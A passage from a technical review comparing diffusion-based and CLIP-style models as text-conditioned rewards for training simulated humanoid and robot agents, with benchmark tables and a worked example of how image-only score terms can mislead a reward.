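| Counting, VisMin | 39 | 26 | 65 |
| Counting, SPEC | 23 | 18 | 42 |

Against the larger CLIP model, the Winoground lead shrinks to two points. OpenCLIP is better on word order and much better at counting. Stable Diffusion 3 is clearly better at judging where things are, but not at judging relations in general. TADPoLe uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose close relative in the first column shows hardly any advantage. It scores 13% on VisMin relations, where guessing would give 25%. It also did worse than OpenCLIP on three small sets of action images, which are closer to what a behaviour reward has to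 judge.

The scoring rule matters as much as the model. Jeong and colleagues also tried Discffusion, which scores images using the generator's attention maps, which link words to regions of the image. With the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, Discffusion raised accuracy on the two word-order tests from 32% to 85% and from 23% to 72%. The generator evidently contains information about word order that the noise error hardly reflects.

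In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared the kinds of mistakes made by Stable Diffusion 2, used as a classifier, and the OpenCLIP model from the table above. Shown a strawberry and a banana, a model may accept "a yellow strawberry" because something in the picture is yellow. Stable Diffusion 2 made this kind of mistake less often than OpenCLIP in all seven categories tested, although it picked the right caption more often in only five. With ordinary fruit colours, it gave a fruit the other fruit's colour in 64% of cases, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP.

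Large objects and backgrounds also affected the diffusion classifier's accuracy more than OpenCLIP's. When the wrong caption differed only in a small object beside a large one, the diffusion classifier was right 59% of the time and OpenCLIP 77%. A conflicting background texture lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 19 points and OpenCLIP's by 7. Fathi and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's formula, which adds up errors over the whole image, so large regions contribute most to the total.

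TADPoLe's reward terms also average over the whole image. In its scene, the grass and sky fill far more of the frame than a humanoid's hands, so a prompt about hands on hips may have only a small effect on the reward. The problem could be less severe than in the caption tests, because the background changes less than the body during a rollout. Nobody has measured this on simulated humanoids.

Simulated frames also look different from the photographs in these benchmarks, and diffusion classifiers are sensitive to such differences. Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy fell by up to 40 points when it classified images made by another version of Stable Diffusion instead of its own. Jeong and colleagues recovered much of this accuracy on some benchmarks by using a few labelled examples to reweight the noise levels. Accuracy on one test of colours and objects rose from 63% to 98%, but a user with a new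 prompt would not have the labels this method needs.

### From matching captions to rewarding behaviour

A model that is better at these tests may still give a worse reward. The tests fix the image and compare captions, whereas in training the prompt stays fixed and the images change. Suppose that a score has one part $m$ that measures the match and another part $b$ that depends only on the image, such as its lighting or clutter:

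$$s(x,c)=m(x,c)+b(x)$$

In a caption test, $b$ is the same for every caption and cancels out. In training it doesn't cancel. With these invented scores, a model would pass the caption test perfectly:

| Frame shows | Score for "kneeling" | Score for "standing" |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Standing | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Each frame gets the right caption, but an agent given the prompt "kneeling" would get a higher reward by standing. TADPoLe's reconstruction term should remove some of $b$, whereas a plain CLIP reward has no such correction. The correction might help a denoising reward even where its caption scores are no better, but the caption tests can't measure that benefit.

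Rewards that score frames separately also fail to capture movement. *ViTAL-X* (2026) notes that averaging CLIP's vectors over a video's frames gives "A then B" and "B then A" the same score. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from TADPoLe's) describes how an agent whose single frames are scored against "running" learns to repeat the pose that looks most like running. A better image model would only lead the agent to choose a better pose, not to run.

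The remedy in *MVR* is still a contrastive reward, based on video-text similarity from several camera angles. Its influence decreases as the behaviour improves, so that the task's own reward dominates. *MVR* did better than VLM-RM and RoboCLIP across 19 humanoid and robot-arm tasks, with three seeds on the humanoid tasks. The study had no generative baseline, but it shows that VLM-RM and RoboCLIP are no longer the strongest contrastive rewards.

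### The missing three-way comparison

By 2026 there is a third source of rewards, a vision-language model that answers questions about the frames. *Large Reward Models* (2026) adapts Qwen3-VL-8B for this, with separate versions that compare frames, estimate progress or decide whether the robot has succeeded. A limited search found no 2026 study that tests generative, contrastive and question-answering rewards under one protocol. Existing comparisons differ in which factors they leave uncontrolled, and none of the later ones on trained policies used human votes.

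| Comparison | Environment data | Model size | Learning algorithm | Other rewards | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TADPoLe and VLM-RM, robot arm | None for either | Not matched | Same | Same success signal | Simulator's success check |
| GenRL and WM-CLIP | Same recordings | Nearly the same | Same | None | Ground-truth reward |
| RLZero and SigLIP reward | Same recordings | Not matched | Different | None | GPT-4o |
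| TeViR and RoboCLIP | Expert videos of each task for TeViR's generator | Not matched | Same | Exploration bonus for TeViR, none described for RoboCLIP | Simulator's success check |
| GenReward and RoboCLIP, main test | None for GenReward's generator, possibly demonstrations for RoboCLIP | Not matched | Same | Environment reward for GenReward, unclear for RoboCLIP | Ground-truth return |
| Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenCLIP, captions | Same test images | Same text encoder | No policy | No policy | Labelled captions |
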